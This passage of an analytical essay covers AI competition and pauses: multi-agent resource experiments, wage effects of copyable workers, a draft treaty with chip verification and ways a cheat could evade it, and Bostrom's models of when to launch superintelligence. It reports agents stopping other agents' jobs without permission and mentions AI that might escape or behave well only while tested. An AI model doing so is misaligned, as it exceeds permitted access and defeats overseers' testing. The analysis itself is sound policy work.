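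Greed explains little of this. With the computing budget, many agents did nothing, and the share of Sonnet 5 agents that ever acted fell from 66% in teams of four to 10% in teams of sixteen. Agents running on some other models stopped or shrank their neighbours' jobs without permission several times per run, and the group usually finished more valuable work when they did. Messaging didn't always help. At the clinic, Opus 5 teams handled 81% of cases when their agents couldn't message one another and 70% when they could, although both groups could read shared patient notes.

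Better instructions often closed the gap between the teams and the single agent. Opus 5 teams at the clinic reached 95%, above the single agent's 84%, once every agent was told to book urgent patients the same day and to act on information from other callers. The experiment shows that separate agents can waste a shared resource even when none of them wants to harm the others. It is weaker evidence about rival companies, which can use prices and contracts to judge what a resource is worth. The single agent also received everyone's requests directly, and no world authority would be so well informed.

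### Burning the cosmic commons

Over a long enough time, competition for things that nobody owns might use up nearly everything. In *Burning the Cosmic Commons* (1998), economist Robin Hanson analyzes how this could happen as colonists spread from star to star. He assumes that nobody enforces property rights in unclaimed stars, so the first to arrive gets them. He also assumes that colonists differ in what they want and that the process lasts long enough for the fastest to dominate the frontier.

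A colony can use its resources to launch more ships, or to make them faster and tougher. If the colonists at the front are growing in number, some of their descendants can give up part of that growth for speed, pull ahead, and claim the next stars first. This continues until no growth is left. At that point, on average, only one of the ships launched from a star survives to found another colony, however rich the star was. The result resembles the Tullock contest with a huge number of rivals, who together spend almost the prize's full value trying to win it.

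Hanson says his assumptions aren't the only reasonable ones. *Space races*, from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, contrasts his short hops with a model in which ships travel very long distances. Longer trips mean fewer generations, so selection has less time to favour the most reckless colonists, and settling the universe uses only limited resources. Colonists who care about good lives could also race first and enjoy their stars later, losing little by waiting as long as their values survived the race and nobody could take the stars from them.

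Bostrom (2004), in *The future of human evolution*, fears that competition could also eliminate the kinds of being we care about. People sing, joke and play partly because doing so helped their ancestors find mates and allies. Minds that did none of these things might work longer and copy themselves faster. Other minds might hire specialised programs for one mental task after another until nothing conscious was left. The economy could then be enormously productive with nobody to enjoy it. *Technology will destroy human nature* (2012) compares AIs free of moral constraints to Spiegelman's monster, a strand of viral RNA that lost most of its genes over many rounds of copying in a test tube because shorter strands copied faster.

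Nobody knows whether consciousness takes extra resources or comes automatically with useful thinking. If it comes automatically, the worst of these futures can't happen, though a world of conscious workaholics still could. Bostrom argues that under certain conditions the only remedy is a worldwide policy that changes which traits succeed. For instance, governments could tax activities that crowd out worthwhile lives and subsidise those that don't.

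### Workers that anyone can copy

Living standards might change much sooner, because a company can copy a digital worker. Suppose a human programmer earns \$60 an hour, and an equally good digital one costs \$2 an hour to run. Each extra copy at first earns its owner \$58 an hour, so companies make more copies until the price of programming falls to about \$2. A person with nothing else to sell can't charge more than that, even if they need \$4 an hour for food and rent.

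The economist Pascual Restrepo reaches a less extreme version of this result in *We Won't Be Missed* (2025). In his model, pay settles at the value of the computing power needed to do a person's work. That value could be high if computing power has many other good uses. But as computing power grows, workers' share of income approaches zero.

Low wages aren't waste by the definition used here, since customers pay less and owners earn more. Wages can also fall without a race between countries or AI companies, because a jointly governed project that let anybody rent its AI workers would push them down in the same way. A monopolist could keep wages higher by making fewer copies, but it would then produce less.

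Low wages would not necessarily make the digital workers miserable. In *The Age of Em* (2016), Hanson describes an economy run by "ems", software copies of particular human brains. Most of them work nearly all the time for barely enough to pay for their hardware. Hanson argues that most people in history were poor too, and that their lives were generally worth living. Ems, moreover, needn't suffer from hunger, disease or physical pain, and employers would copy people who were good at their jobs and willing to work such hours.

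In *Would Maximally Efficient Work Be Fun?*, a passage from *Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2014) warns against judging digital workers' experience by how we would feel in their place. Owners could adjust the workers' moods directly, so the workers would probably feel whatever made them most productive, which might be cheerful absorption or constant anxiety. Hanson's historical comparison is reasonable for copies of human brains, but it is much less informative about AIs trained from scratch, which may feel nothing.

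People could live well without wages if they owned enough. Hanson expects humans to live like retirees, on their investments, in an economy that grows extremely fast, but those with no savings would depend on charity or insurance. According to the *World Inequality Report 2022*, the poorer half of humanity receives 8.5% of the world's income and owns 2% of its wealth. If all income came from wealth in proportion to ownership, the economy would have to grow a little more than fourfold before this half was, on average, as well off as now. Advanced AI might produce that much growth, but hundreds of millions of people own next to nothing and would still receive almost no income from their wealth.

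They would need transfers, which somebody has to fund. Philip Trammell and Dwarkesh Patel argue in *Capital in the 22nd Century* (2025) that full automation would make inequality grow without limit unless governments taxed capital heavily, and preferably worldwide, since capital can move to wherever taxes are low. Competition between countries makes the transfers harder to fund, though it doesn't cause the fall in wages.

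### Dividing the prize in advance

Rivals could avoid much of this waste without handing control to anyone. Suppose they agree that the winner will divide a fraction $f$ of the prize equally among all of them. Nobody can change its part of that fraction by spending more, so they compete only for the rest, and total spending falls to

$$X = \frac{n-1}{n}(1-f)V.$$

Two companies that agree to share half of a \$100 billion prize spend \$25 billion between them instead of \$50 billion. Each still runs its own laboratory, and a court can enforce the contract. But sharing also weakens the incentive to do useful work. If Zhang and colleagues are right that companies already invest slightly too little in better models, sharing ordinary profits would reduce that investment further. Sharing the gains from dominance makes more sense, but a winner that dominated everybody could refuse to pay.

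Agreed rules can also replace a manager when rivals share a resource. In the software-release setting, Opus 5 agents that knew the order of priority did about as well without a leader as with one, and better than the single agent. Somebody still had to set that order, which is easier for one company's release than for countries that disagree about whose needs come first. A minimum tax on capital would be a similar, limited agreement. It wouldn't have to cover every country, as long as member countries could tax companies that moved out but kept selling to their citizens.

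Unclaimed stars are a harder case. Hanson (2008) wrote that the outcome depends on how strongly our descendants coordinate during a crucial era. In a 1998 mailing-list discussion with the computer engineer Wei Dai, Hanson explained why property rights would be hard to enforce later. If some colonists get ahead of a wave that is holding back, the resources needed to catch them grow roughly exponentially with their lead. Dai suggested that other colonists nearby could do the enforcing, but they would have to give up some of their own progress. A treaty would be much easier to enforce before the first ships left, when inspectors could still reach every launch site. But it would have to bind the colonists' descendants for millions of years, and an agreement that could do that would be very close to a singleton.

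## How a pause would work and how it could fail

Proposals for pausing AI differ mainly in who stops, what they stop doing and what would let them start again. Hardly any would stop people from using existing AI.

| Design | What it bans | What stays legal | What ends it |
|---|---|---|---|
| One company or country stops alone | Its own larger training runs | Everything, for everyone else | Its own decision |
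| Short agreed pause | Training more capable models | Existing models, making chips, most research | A date |
| Conditional halt (MIRI's draft treaty) | Large training runs, and research on better algorithms and AI chips | Existing models, making chips under supervision, AI for specific jobs | Agreed conditions |
| Building the ability to halt | Hiding chips from inspectors | Nearly everything else | Governments decide whether to use it |

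### Stopping alone, or for a few months

Anthropic once promised to pause alone if necessary. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by Williams and Freund, describes how the company's safety policy committed it to pause if it couldn't keep risks at an acceptable level. Anthropic (2026) replaced that policy in February. The new version drops the commitment, according to the news site Firstpost, and the company cited stronger competition and a lack of effective regulation. The promise had lasted less than two and a half years. A country that paused alone would also face pressure from competitors, though MIRI's *Summary*, a short 2026 version of Barnett and Scher's paper, suggests the United States could use a domestic pause as leverage to get a global one.

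The best-known call for a short pause was an open letter that the Future of Life Institute, an American nonprofit, published in March 2023. More than 30,000 people eventually signed it. They asked every AI laboratory to stop training models more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest, for at least six months, and to spend the time writing shared safety rules. The signatories wanted governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories refused. No leading laboratory stopped, and no government imposed a moratorium. Elon Musk, who had signed, announced his own AI company that July.

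Even if everyone had agreed to pause, six months would have been too short to check that they were complying. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues gives governments 120 days, about two thirds of six months, to find and register their AI chips. A fixed end date also lets companies prepare to start a bigger training run the day after. A short pause makes more sense as a stopgap. MIRI imagines governments declaring one after an AI disaster and using the time to set up a lasting moratorium.

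### Halting until conditions are met

The Statement on Superintelligence, which tens of thousands of people signed in late 2025, calls for a ban that would lift only once there is scientific agreement and public support. Taken literally, it bans only superintelligence itself, so companies could keep building better models until one turned out to be superintelligent. Scher and colleagues point out that nobody can reliably predict what a model will be able to do before it is trained. Their proposed treaty therefore limits training runs to $10^{24}$ operations.

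Under the treaty, nobody could use more than $10^{23}$ operations to further train existing models. Companies could develop AI for specific jobs such as driving or diagnosing disease, and the treaty's technical body could let some of these projects exceed the limit. Factories could keep making AI chips, but engineers couldn't design faster or more efficient ones. Mid-sized training runs, which inspectors would have to approve, could use only methods from an official list.

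Governments could also build the means to halt AI development without using them yet. MIRI favours starting on this "off switch" now, because it could take years to build and governments can agree that a halt should be possible without agreeing that one is necessary. But a halt gets harder to enforce as AI improves. Once developers have trained a model that can do serious harm or automate AI research, inspectors have to watch how people use the models they already have, as well as check that limits on new training runs are followed. A government that waits for a clear warning before using the switch may also never get one.

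### From the chip factory to the data centre

Inspectors could check compliance with a pause by counting chips, since they can't see how dangerous an algorithm is. Training a frontier model takes thousands of specialised chips, and very few companies can make them. Nvidia designs most of them, TSMC in Taiwan makes around 90% of the advanced processors they contain, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print the finest circuits. Inspectors at the chip factories could record each new chip and follow it through packaging, sale and installation. They would need the same access in China, which has a growing chip industry.

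A pause would have to cover chips that have already left the factory. The draft treaty requires governments to declare every cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s, an Nvidia chip widely used for AI. Sixteen H100s cost about \$500,000 in 2025, so the rule would affect very few hobbyists. Scher and colleagues say that a site with 100,000 of these chips is easy to find from its size and power use, and that intelligence agencies could probably find one with 10,000. They are unsure about sites with 1,000 chips and expect those with fewer than 100 to be quite difficult to find. To find small sites, police would have to rely on sales records, interviews and whistleblowers.

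Satellite images are useful for monitoring large data centers. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* compared images of sites in the United Arab Emirates and Tennessee with commercial announcements about them and found inconsistencies.

Inspectors have to enter a building to learn what its chips are doing. Training a new model requires chips to exchange far more data than running a finished one does. If inspectors make an operator connect its chips with slow cables, the chips can still run finished models but can't easily train a large one together. Inspectors can also measure power use and rerun some of the work an operator has declared to see whether the results match. Chips with secure built-in monitoring would require fewer visits, but Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that such chips were two to five years away.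 Until then, operators would have to switch off any chips that inspectors couldn't monitor.

A country that suspects a secret site could request a special inspection, and the accused country would have to let inspectors in within 24 hours of the executive council's approval. But the council must approve the inspection unanimously, and the United States and China both sit on it, so either could veto an inspection of its own territory. A veto would look very suspicious, and each country would still have its spies. Even so, the accuser might have to decide whether to sabotage a site without knowing what was in it.

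### What a cheat could hide

In *Introducing Plan A*, the AI Futures Project estimates that the United States and China could locate 98.5% of existing chips. It assumes that a cheater hides the other 1.5% and uses them to train the most dangerous military AI it can. It calculates that this AI would take more than a decade to reach an intelligence explosion and give its owner a decisive strategic advantage.

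Finding 98.5% of the world's AI chips would be difficult. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought computing power equal to 660,000 H100s into China by the end of 2025, despite American export controls. The true figure could be from 290,000 to 1.6 million. The central estimate was about 3% of the world's stock, so even if inspectors had found every other chip, they would still have needed to find half of the smuggled ones. Inspectors would have better tools than the journalists and prosecutors whose evidence Epoch AI used. But a Chinese government that wanted to cheat could start with the chips that smugglers and buyers were already hiding.

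By the same figures, 1.5% was still equal to about 330,000 H100s at the end of 2025, or half of what Musk's company xAI had. If a cheat could run all these chips together at half their maximum speed, it would pass the draft treaty's limit on a training run in under an hour. The limit itself would hardly slow such a project down. Having to invent superintelligence in secret, with a small share of the world's chips and researchers, would slow it more.

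The estimate also comes from a plan in which legal AI keeps improving, so a cheat has to overtake everyone else. During a halt, a cheat would have fewer new algorithms to copy but would need much less progress to get ahead.

### When small computers are enough

Better algorithms would make hidden chips more dangerous. Scher and colleagues cite research showing that the number of operations needed to train a model of a given ability falls by a factor of three each year. If a cheat's algorithms improve by a factor $g$ each year, 1.5% of the world's chips can do the work of today's whole stock after

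$$t = \frac{\ln(1/0.015)}{\ln g}$$

years. At the historical rate, $g=3$, that takes a little under four years. If the halt cuts $g$ to 1.4, it takes about twelve and a half. Matching today's whole stock isn't the same as building superintelligence, but the calculation suggests that a decade of safety depends on slowing research a great deal, or at least on keeping the results from cheats.

Progress in algorithms would also make the limits on legal computing less effective. At the historical rate, inspectors would have to cut the 16-chip threshold to a single chip after about two and a half years, and eventually monitor home computers. A breakthrough would be worse because it might come without warning. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, was equivalent to about two years of ordinary progress.

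The treaty would ban the research. Scher and colleagues estimate that the top AI companies employ around 5,000 technical staff, of whom only hundreds are critical. Governments would interview former AI researchers, keep track of where they worked and place auditors in high-risk organisations. The ban might well stop most progress, since most researchers want a legal job and a field that can't publish or raise money moves slowly. It would be less effective against a few people developing a new kind of AI on ordinary computers, and it might not stop a government from secretly using existing AIs as researchers. In 2025, Scher and colleagues thought existing AIs weren't obviously capable enough for this to matter much, but that is harder to believe of today's coding agents.

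### Policing ideas

The research ban is also the most oppressive part of the plan. Governments would punish people for developing ideas, and would have a reason to widen the ban whenever a new approach looked promising. Scher and colleagues suggest that governments might explore treating the deliberate pursuit of superintelligence as a crime against humanity. A commenter on the AI Futures Project's announcement of its scenario warned that restricting what researchers can say would make it harder for the public to assess the risks of AI.

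The main reply is that racing could lead to something much worse. If a private company built an aligned superintelligence, between one and ten people might end up controlling it, with little to stop them from ruling permanently. American law has also restricted information about nuclear weapons since 1946, even when private citizens discover it, and the United States has remained a democracy. This reply is a good argument for preferring a halt to a race, but a weaker one for preferring a halt to coordinated development, which could also keep a private company from seizing power and might not need to ban so much research.

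Another participant in the AI Futures Project discussion proposed that governments let research continue but severely limit the supply of computing power. The participant guessed that this would gain 15 to 30 years in many cases. Governments would avoid most of the policing of researchers, but the halt would be more vulnerable to a breakthrough that needed few chips.

MIRI considers permanent tyranny much more likely if a halt comes after one country has won a race, because the winner would then be policing everyone else.

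### Chips pile up

Limiting training doesn't necessarily stop the growth of computing power. Companies would still buy chips to run existing models, and many of those chips could also train new ones. The danger, known as a hardware overhang, is that computing power builds up during the pause and AI then improves in one sudden jump.

Suppose the world's stock of chips doubles every year during a four-year pause. When the pause ends, or somebody breaks it, developers can train models with 16 times as much computing power as before. If algorithms have also kept improving threefold each year, the combined effect is equivalent to nearly 1,300 times as much computing power. Safety researchers would have gained four years to prepare, but would then face several generations of progress at once.

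The draft treaty would let its executive council limit how many AI chips factories make each year. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) also proposes that governments raise the limit on training in steps. These measures could prevent a jump when a halt ends as planned, but they would help less if a country suddenly broke the agreement, because existing chips can already train models far above the limit.

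Destroying the chips and the factories would be safer in that respect. Scher and colleagues think a country might then need a decade or more to build what superintelligence requires, which would give other countries much longer to intervene. They decided against it because people would lose the AI services they now use. If inspections turned out to work badly, that trade-off would be worth reconsidering.

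### Stopping while others carry on

A pause that only careful developers observe could leave frontier development to reckless ones. The draft treaty is meant to prevent this by putting non-members at a disadvantage. Members would normally refuse to sell them AI chips or the machines that make them, and could also stop them from renting chips over the internet. Members themselves could buy and run chips under supervision. This gives countries a strong incentive to join as long as the United States and China both want the treaty to work, since together they can put pressure on nearly every part of the supply chain. If a country continued development anyway, members could impose sanctions and, as a last resort, use sabotage or force.

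In case this fails, Finke would let a member withdraw with four months' notice in extraordinary circumstances, such as an outsider catching up. He chose four months because the fastest construction of a frontier data centre has taken about that long. The clause would help members avoid being overtaken, but it would also let one determined outsider end the halt for everybody.

### When governments lose interest

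Arms control agreements often end before the danger they address has passed. The United States left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002. Russia suspended its participation in New START, a treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear weapons, in 2023, and the treaty has since expired. *Introducing Plan A* notes that the nuclear deal with Iran barely lasted two years. The Non-Proliferation Treaty has been in force since 1970, and only North Korea has withdrawn, but India and Pakistan never joined and both built nuclear weapons. The world has survived these few exceptions, but Scher and colleagues believe that with superintelligence a single exception could be fatal.

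An agreement with a 5% chance of collapsing each year has a 60% chance of lasting ten years and a 21% chance of lasting thirty. That is a serious problem for a halt that might need to last decades, although even ten years would help if safety research advanced much faster than chips and algorithms in that time.

### Safety research during a halt

During a pause, researchers could keep working with the 50 to 100 models that developers had trained with more than $10^{24}$ operations by mid-2025. They could study how these models reach their answers, try to make them break their rules, and test ways to contain models they don't trust. Engineers could build better ways to monitor chips. Theorists could work on AI whose safety they can prove mathematically, though many developers regard this as intractable.

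During a halt, alignment researchers couldn't test their methods on the more capable AIs the methods are meant for. Scher and colleagues themselves expect much harder alignment problems to appear only in advanced systems, so researchers would lose some of the most useful evidence. A halt would also rule out using more capable AIs as alignment researchers. Scher and colleagues accept this second loss because they doubt that anyone could trust what such AIs produced.

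The treaty could also hinder safety research by restricting new training methods. If researchers developed a new way to train honest models, they couldn't use it in a run above $10^{22}$ operations until officials added it to the approved list. Officials would have to be careful, because a method that makes a model easier to steer might also make it more capable. But if they were too cautious, they would delay the research that the halt was supposed to make time for.

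### Deciding when it is over

Finke examined eight treaties and pairs of treaties on weapons and the environment, and found that none sets conditions for ending the treaty once it has achieved its purpose. Most only explain how a country can leave. A pause meant to be temporary needs such conditions, but good ones are hard to write.

If governments agree to lift the pause after several years without a serious AI accident, anyone who wants to prolong it can cause one. A good record with today's models is also weak evidence about stronger ones. If governments instead require models to pass a safety test, companies will design models to pass it. Finke describes one system that testers attacked for a total of 3,000 hours without any of them succeeding on all ten test cases. When an open challenge invited more people to try, several succeeded on all ten within five days.

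Finke suggests a five-year halt, during which a new organisation would propose conditions for raising the limit. If governments couldn't agree on the conditions, they could extend the halt by two years or end it. A government that wanted to race would then only have to reject the conditions and the extension to end the halt. In the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, the United States and China must both agree to any permanent change to the limit, so it stays in place if they disagree. This helps protect the halt from an impatient government, but it also lets either country keep the limit after it is no longer needed, perhaps to hold back a rival.

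Scher and colleagues suggest lifting the halt once alignment researchers have a years-long record of success, experts agree that their methods would work on superintelligence, and strong controls against misuse are in place. A single, internationally monitored project might then go first. Nobody would have tried the methods on anything close to superintelligence, so the project would have to move slowly enough to find out whether the experts were wrong.

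## How long a delay is worth its cost

About 170,000 people die every day, mostly from ageing and disease. If superintelligence could prevent these deaths, about 62 million more people would die for each year it is delayed. But launching it too early could kill everyone. Several researchers have tried to work out how long to wait if waiting makes the launch safer.

### Now or never

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) begins with a choice between launching superintelligence immediately and never building it. He counts only the interests of people alive today, which philosophers call a person-affecting view. An impersonal view also counts people who might exist later.

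Let $m_0$ be a person's yearly chance of dying without superintelligence and $m_1$ the yearly chance after a successful launch. Let $q_0$ and $q_1$ be the quality of life before and after. If launching has a probability $x$ of killing everyone, it still gives people more good years on average as long as

$$x < 1-\frac{q_0\,m_1}{q_1\,m_0}.$$

People today have about 40 years left on average, so $m_0 = 1/40$. If medicine could keep everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old in a rich country, they would live about another 1,400 years, so $m_1 = 1/1400$. With no change in quality of life, the limit is $1-40/1400$, or about 97%. If superintelligence added only 20 years to people's lives, the limit would be 33%.

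The 97% figure is easy to misread. At that risk, average remaining life expectancy is 42 years, slightly above the current 40, but this average combines a 3% chance of a very long life with a 97% chance of immediate death. The comparison also leaves out the option of waiting. Bostrom likens superintelligence to risky surgery for a fatal heart condition, and a patient who would choose a dangerous operation over certain death may still prefer to wait for a better surgeon. In the online discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, he wrote that it could be highly misleading to call a 97% risk "acceptable".

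### When waiting stops paying

To include waiting, suppose that the launch risk starts at $p_0$ and safety research reduces it at a continuous rate $r$, so that after $t$ years it is $P = p_0e^{-rt}$. In Bostrom's model, the average number of years a person has left is then

$$E(t)=\frac{1-e^{-m_0t}}{m_0}+e^{-m_0t}\,(1-P)\,\frac{1}{m_1}.$$

The first term is the time people live before the launch. The second is the chance of living to see it, times the chance that it goes well, times the length of life afterwards. Setting the derivative to zero gives

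$$rP + m_1 = m_0(1-P), \qquad\text{so}\qquad P^*=\frac{m_0-m_1}{m_0+r}, \qquad t^*=\frac{1}{r}\ln\frac{p_0}{P^*}.$$

In an invented case, the risk starts at 50% and falls continuously at 10% a year. Waiting stops being worthwhile after about 9.5 years, when the risk reaches about 19%. Another year would then lower the risk by about 1.9 percentage points. But 2.5% of people would die during that year, and each would have had an 81% chance of surviving the launch, so the loss is about 2.0 points. The value of the extra year of ordinary life makes up the small difference.

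Now suppose that all that matters is whether humanity survives. The deaths of individuals no longer count as a cost of waiting, but the background hazard does. If it is a constant $h$ each year, and a successful launch ends all later danger, humanity's chance of survival is

$$e^{-ht}(1-P),$$

which is highest when

$$rP=h(1-P), \qquad\text{so}\qquad P^*=\frac{h}{h+r}.$$

Delay is worthwhile as long as the chance of a successful launch grows each year by a percentage greater than the annual background hazard. If that hazard is 0.1%, waiting is worthwhile until the launch risk falls to about 1%, which takes about 39 years. Bostrom credits a version of this rule to a 2021 model by Binder.

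| Launch date | Launch risk | Average years left for people alive today | Chance that humanity survives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Now | 50% | 700 | 50% |
| After 9.5 years | 19% | 899 | 80% |
| After 39 years | 1% | 545 | 95% |

The longer delay is the best of the three for humanity but the worst for people alive today, because more than 60% of them would die before the launch. This conflict remains even if the risk is much smaller. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) cites surveys in which the median AI researcher put the risk at 5 to 10%. If the risk starts at 10%, people who cared only about themselves should launch at once, but under the survival rule they would wait 23 years.

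The model probably overstates how impatient existing people should be. It assumes that 2.5% of them die each year from the start, but the actual figure of 62 million deaths a year is less than 1% of the world's population. Most people are decades away from a high risk of death. With a mortality rate of 0.8%, waiting would be worthwhile until the launch risk fell to about 7%, after 20 years. The best delay is probably between 9.5 and 20 years, because today's population would age during the wait.

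### Whose future counts

Bostrom himself is famous for the impersonal view. His *Astronomical Waste* (2003) argued that even a very long delay in technology can be worthwhile if it lowers existential risk. Suppose civilisation could flourish for a billion years. A ten-year delay gives up one hundred-millionth of that future, so it is worthwhile if it lowers the risk of extinction by more than one in a hundred million. On this view, almost any delay that makes the launch safer is worth having, until the background risk during the delay cancels out the added safety.

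*Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, objects that people can predict only the short-term effects of their actions. This is a good reason to distrust most plans for the distant future, but it is less convincing about extinction, whose long-term effect is unusually easy to predict. Oliver Habryka, who helps run the forum LessWrong, made this point about extinction in the discussion of Bostrom's paper.

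Habryka's main complaint was that the person-affecting view ignores something nearly everyone cares about. He compared it to the outlook of someone who would kill anybody to live longer. If earlier generations had followed it, he wrote, they would have gambled everything on tiny chances of immortality. Bostrom replied that governments spend far more on their current citizens than on future ones, and often leave future generations in debt. He also said he doesn't endorse the view as the whole truth, but that if ethics is complicated, it helps to study one part at a time, as his earlier papers did for the impersonal view. Habryka answered that caring less about future people is very different from being indifferent to extinction.

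Habryka is right about that difference, and it greatly affects the result. Another commenter recalculated the case in which the launch risk starts at 20% and falls by 10% a year. Purely selfish people would wait eight months and could then expect to live another 1,120 years. If they had a fairly mild concern for future generations, enough to give up a tenth of those years for them, they would wait 11 years, and the risk at launch would fall from about 19% to 6%.

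Economists have studied the same trade-off in models of economic growth. Bostrom summarises a 2024 paper by Charles Jones in which a planner decides how long to run an AI that speeds up growth but carries a constant yearly risk of extinction. The best choice depends heavily on how quickly extra consumption loses its value. People who are already comfortable gain little from being twice as rich, so they shouldn't risk much for it. But if the AI also lowers death rates, the planner should tolerate far more risk. In a 2020 paper, Leopold Aschenbrenner argues that growth might eventually make the world safer, since richer societies can spend more on protection. Getting through the dangerous period faster could then be worth a higher risk along the way.

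### Discounting, caution and the pace of research

People may also care less about distant years. With a discount rate of 3% a year, an average of 1,400 more years is worth about 33 years of life today, and 40 more years is worth about 18. The limit for launching now rather than never drops from 97% to 44%.

Bostrom also considers the possibilities that life is better after the launch and that people value their first extra decades more than their last. People with that preference would turn down a coin toss between doubling their remaining life and dying immediately. The table gives the waiting times he finds best when the launch risk starts at 50%.

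| Yearly fall in launch risk | Counting life-years only | With a 3% discount rate | Also with life twice as good after launch | Also with risk aversion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | Launch now | Never launch | Launch now | Launch now |
| 1% | Launch now | 29 years | Launch now | 4.4 years |
| 10% | 9.4 years | 11.3 years | 6.7 years | 8.4 years |
| 50% | 3.9 years | 3.9 years | 3.2 years | 3.6 years |

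These choices hardly matter when safety research is fast, because the launch soon becomes safe enough for almost anyone. If research is slow, they can move the best launch date from now to a generation from now. Discounting the future by itself favours waiting, because it reduces the value of a very long life. But if life would be much better after the launch, impatient people want it to start sooner.

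Nobody has measured how fast safety research would reduce the risk. Gan uses an example from the AI Futures Project, which judges that strict safety rules would cut the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 40%. Gan treats those rules as a one-year pause. If risk kept falling at that rate from a starting point of 50%, people who counted only their own life-years would wait about four years and launch when the risk reached about 4%. If it fell by only 1% a year, they would launch immediately. Anyone who recommends a date therefore relies on a guess about research productivity, whatever their ethical views.

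A delay also hurts customers, who have to wait for better AI and may get less computing power in the meantime. In Gan's model, a company first puts all its computing power into safety, then follows its original development plan. It can catch up on lost computing because its stock of chips keeps growing. With the AI Futures Project's figures, the plan of this kind that hurts customers least while keeping the monthly danger below a fixed ceiling takes 7.5 months of safety work. Customers lose 4.1% of the value they would have received over five years. If research were about 30% less productive, the company would need a full year and all its spare computing power. Customers would get nothing for two and a half years and lose 13% of the five-year value. The chance of catastrophe would be 8%, compared with 75% at full speed in the original scenario. Given these risks, the loss to customers is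 a weak argument against delay.

The loss of life from a delay varies more from person to person. In the invented case, where a 50% risk falls by 10% a year, someone who expects to live ten more years should want to launch within about a month, while someone who expects to live sixty more should want to wait 13 years. Bostrom adds that poor and unhappy people have less to lose, so giving extra weight to the worst off would usually mean launching sooner.

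### Pausing at the end

In the simplest version of the model, safety improves at a steady rate. Bostrom thinks progress would speed up once developers had the finished system to work with, then slow down as the easiest problems ran out. In one of his scenarios, risk falls by 70% a year for the first 3.6 months after the system exists, 25% a year for the next twelve months, 5% a year for five years and 2% a year after that. A launch risk of 50% would fall to about 35% after 3.6 months and 26% after 1.3 years. With his middle values for discounting and risk aversion, the best time to launch is at 1.3 years.

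In this model it can even make sense to hurry to build the system before pausing, a strategy Bostrom sums up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". Suppose that developers would normally need ten years to build the system, and that safety research reduced the risk by 5% a year in that time. After those ten years and the 1.3-year pause, the risk would be about 16%. If they could have the system today, the existing people in Bostrom's model would rather take it, pause for 1.3 years and accept a risk of 26%.

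A late pause also lets developers change their plans in response to test results. Bostrom models a test after every 20% reduction in risk, and the system's chance of failing each test equals its current risk. Such a test often identifies a very dangerous system but can't reliably distinguish a 10% risk from a 20% one. In one scenario, testing lengthens the average wait from 1.5 to 3.0 years and cuts the average launch risk from 15.1% to 11.5%. In another, good results let developers launch about two years sooner, at a slightly higher risk. Testing doesn't help if developers would launch regardless of the results.

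The case for a late pause depends on developers being able to study the finished system safely. Most of Bostrom's calculations treat the danger from AI as a single risk taken at launch. Gan separates the danger of moving to a more capable model from the danger of having one in use, and a pause removes only the first. In Gan's full-speed scenario, the strongest model would have a 45% chance of causing a catastrophe in its first month of use, even if nobody developed it further. That figure follows from the AI Futures Project's pessimistic estimate, and a well-confined system should be less dangerous than one in general use. But if the system could escape, or behave well only while people were testing it, the best time to pause would be earlier.

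### How a pause can backfire

These calculations assume that someone can choose a date and keep to it. A real attempt at a pause might not go as planned, and Bostrom lists more than a dozen ways it could do harm. Besides the problems of cheating and accumulating chips, an early pause might seem pointless and make people unwilling to pause again when it mattered. If governments exempted military projects, they would push AI towards destructive uses and secrecy. People who gave loud warnings could lose credibility if no disaster followed. A recession caused by the pause might make countries more hostile to one another.

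A pause could also continue after it has served its purpose. Bostrom compares this to a swimmer who decides to enter cold water but keeps putting it off for another minute. The model doesn't imply waiting three more years, every year, forever, though one commenter worried that it did. Its rule is to launch when the risk falls to a certain level, and research brings the risk closer to that level each year. But officials who are neither very old nor very ill have little personal reason to hurry, and could keep finding new reasons to wait.

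Bostrom thinks the least dangerous kind of pause is one in which the leading developer uses up its own lead. This needs no new enforcement agency, but it ends when a competitor catches up, perhaps within months. A government ban could last longer, and an international one longer still, but the danger that the ban becomes permanent or needs oppressive enforcement grows too.

Some commenters replied that several items on the list describe failed pauses, and that a successful pause would prevent them. That is true, but governments can only choose to attempt a pause, so they have to consider how the attempt might fail. The list is also an incomplete guide to policy, because it includes no probabilities and most of its dangers have counterparts in a race, where countries also militarise AI and distrust one another.

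### Consent and longer lives

In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematician Olle Häggström objects that Bostrom says nothing about consent. A heart patient decides whether to have the operation, while a company or government that launched superintelligence would decide for everyone. Häggström wants a solid majority of the world's population to agree first, though he doesn't demand unanimity, which would amount to a ban. He also doubts that most people would accept even a 1% chance of being killed in 2030 for the prospect of living to 1,000.

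Jan Kulveit, who co-wrote *Gradual Disempowerment*, made a related complaint in the forum discussion. He wrote that people want their children to be happy and the world to continue, and that a count of healthy life-years misses this. Bostrom answered that a patient can use an analysis of the risks without letting the analyst decide, and that the same goes for AI. He also argued that concern for children favours waiting while concern for ageing parents favours hurrying, so the two may roughly cancel out. His first answer is fair, but it leaves open who should decide. In the second, he overlooks an asymmetry, since parents who want their family to continue after them lose that too if everyone dies.

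Critics also questioned the figure of 1,400 years. Bostrom said he chose it to illustrate a point, and that his later models don't depend much on it because discounting makes very distant years nearly worthless. A more serious problem is that the benefits might not reach everyone. If only a tenth of the survivors got the longer life and the rest lived as long as people do now, the 97% limit would fall to 77%. If only one in a hundred did, it would fall to 25%. The model also leaves out futures worse than death, such as permanent servitude under whoever controlled the AI.

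Several commenters noted that people might also live longer through anti-ageing research or cryonics, the freezing of bodies or brains in the hope of reviving them later. Bostrom agreed that progress in either would justify a longer delay. He estimates that if researchers could cut the rate of age-related decline by 90% within five years, waiting 50 years would lead to fewer deaths than waiting ten does now. He considers such progress slow so far, and thinks few people would choose cryonics even if it worked. One critic pointed out that he never estimates how likely a breakthrough is, even though one would greatly change his answer. This is a gap in the argument for hurrying, and the possibility of a breakthrough gives governments that want a pause a reason to spend heavily on medical research, including research that uses existing AI.

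### A planner's date and a rival's date

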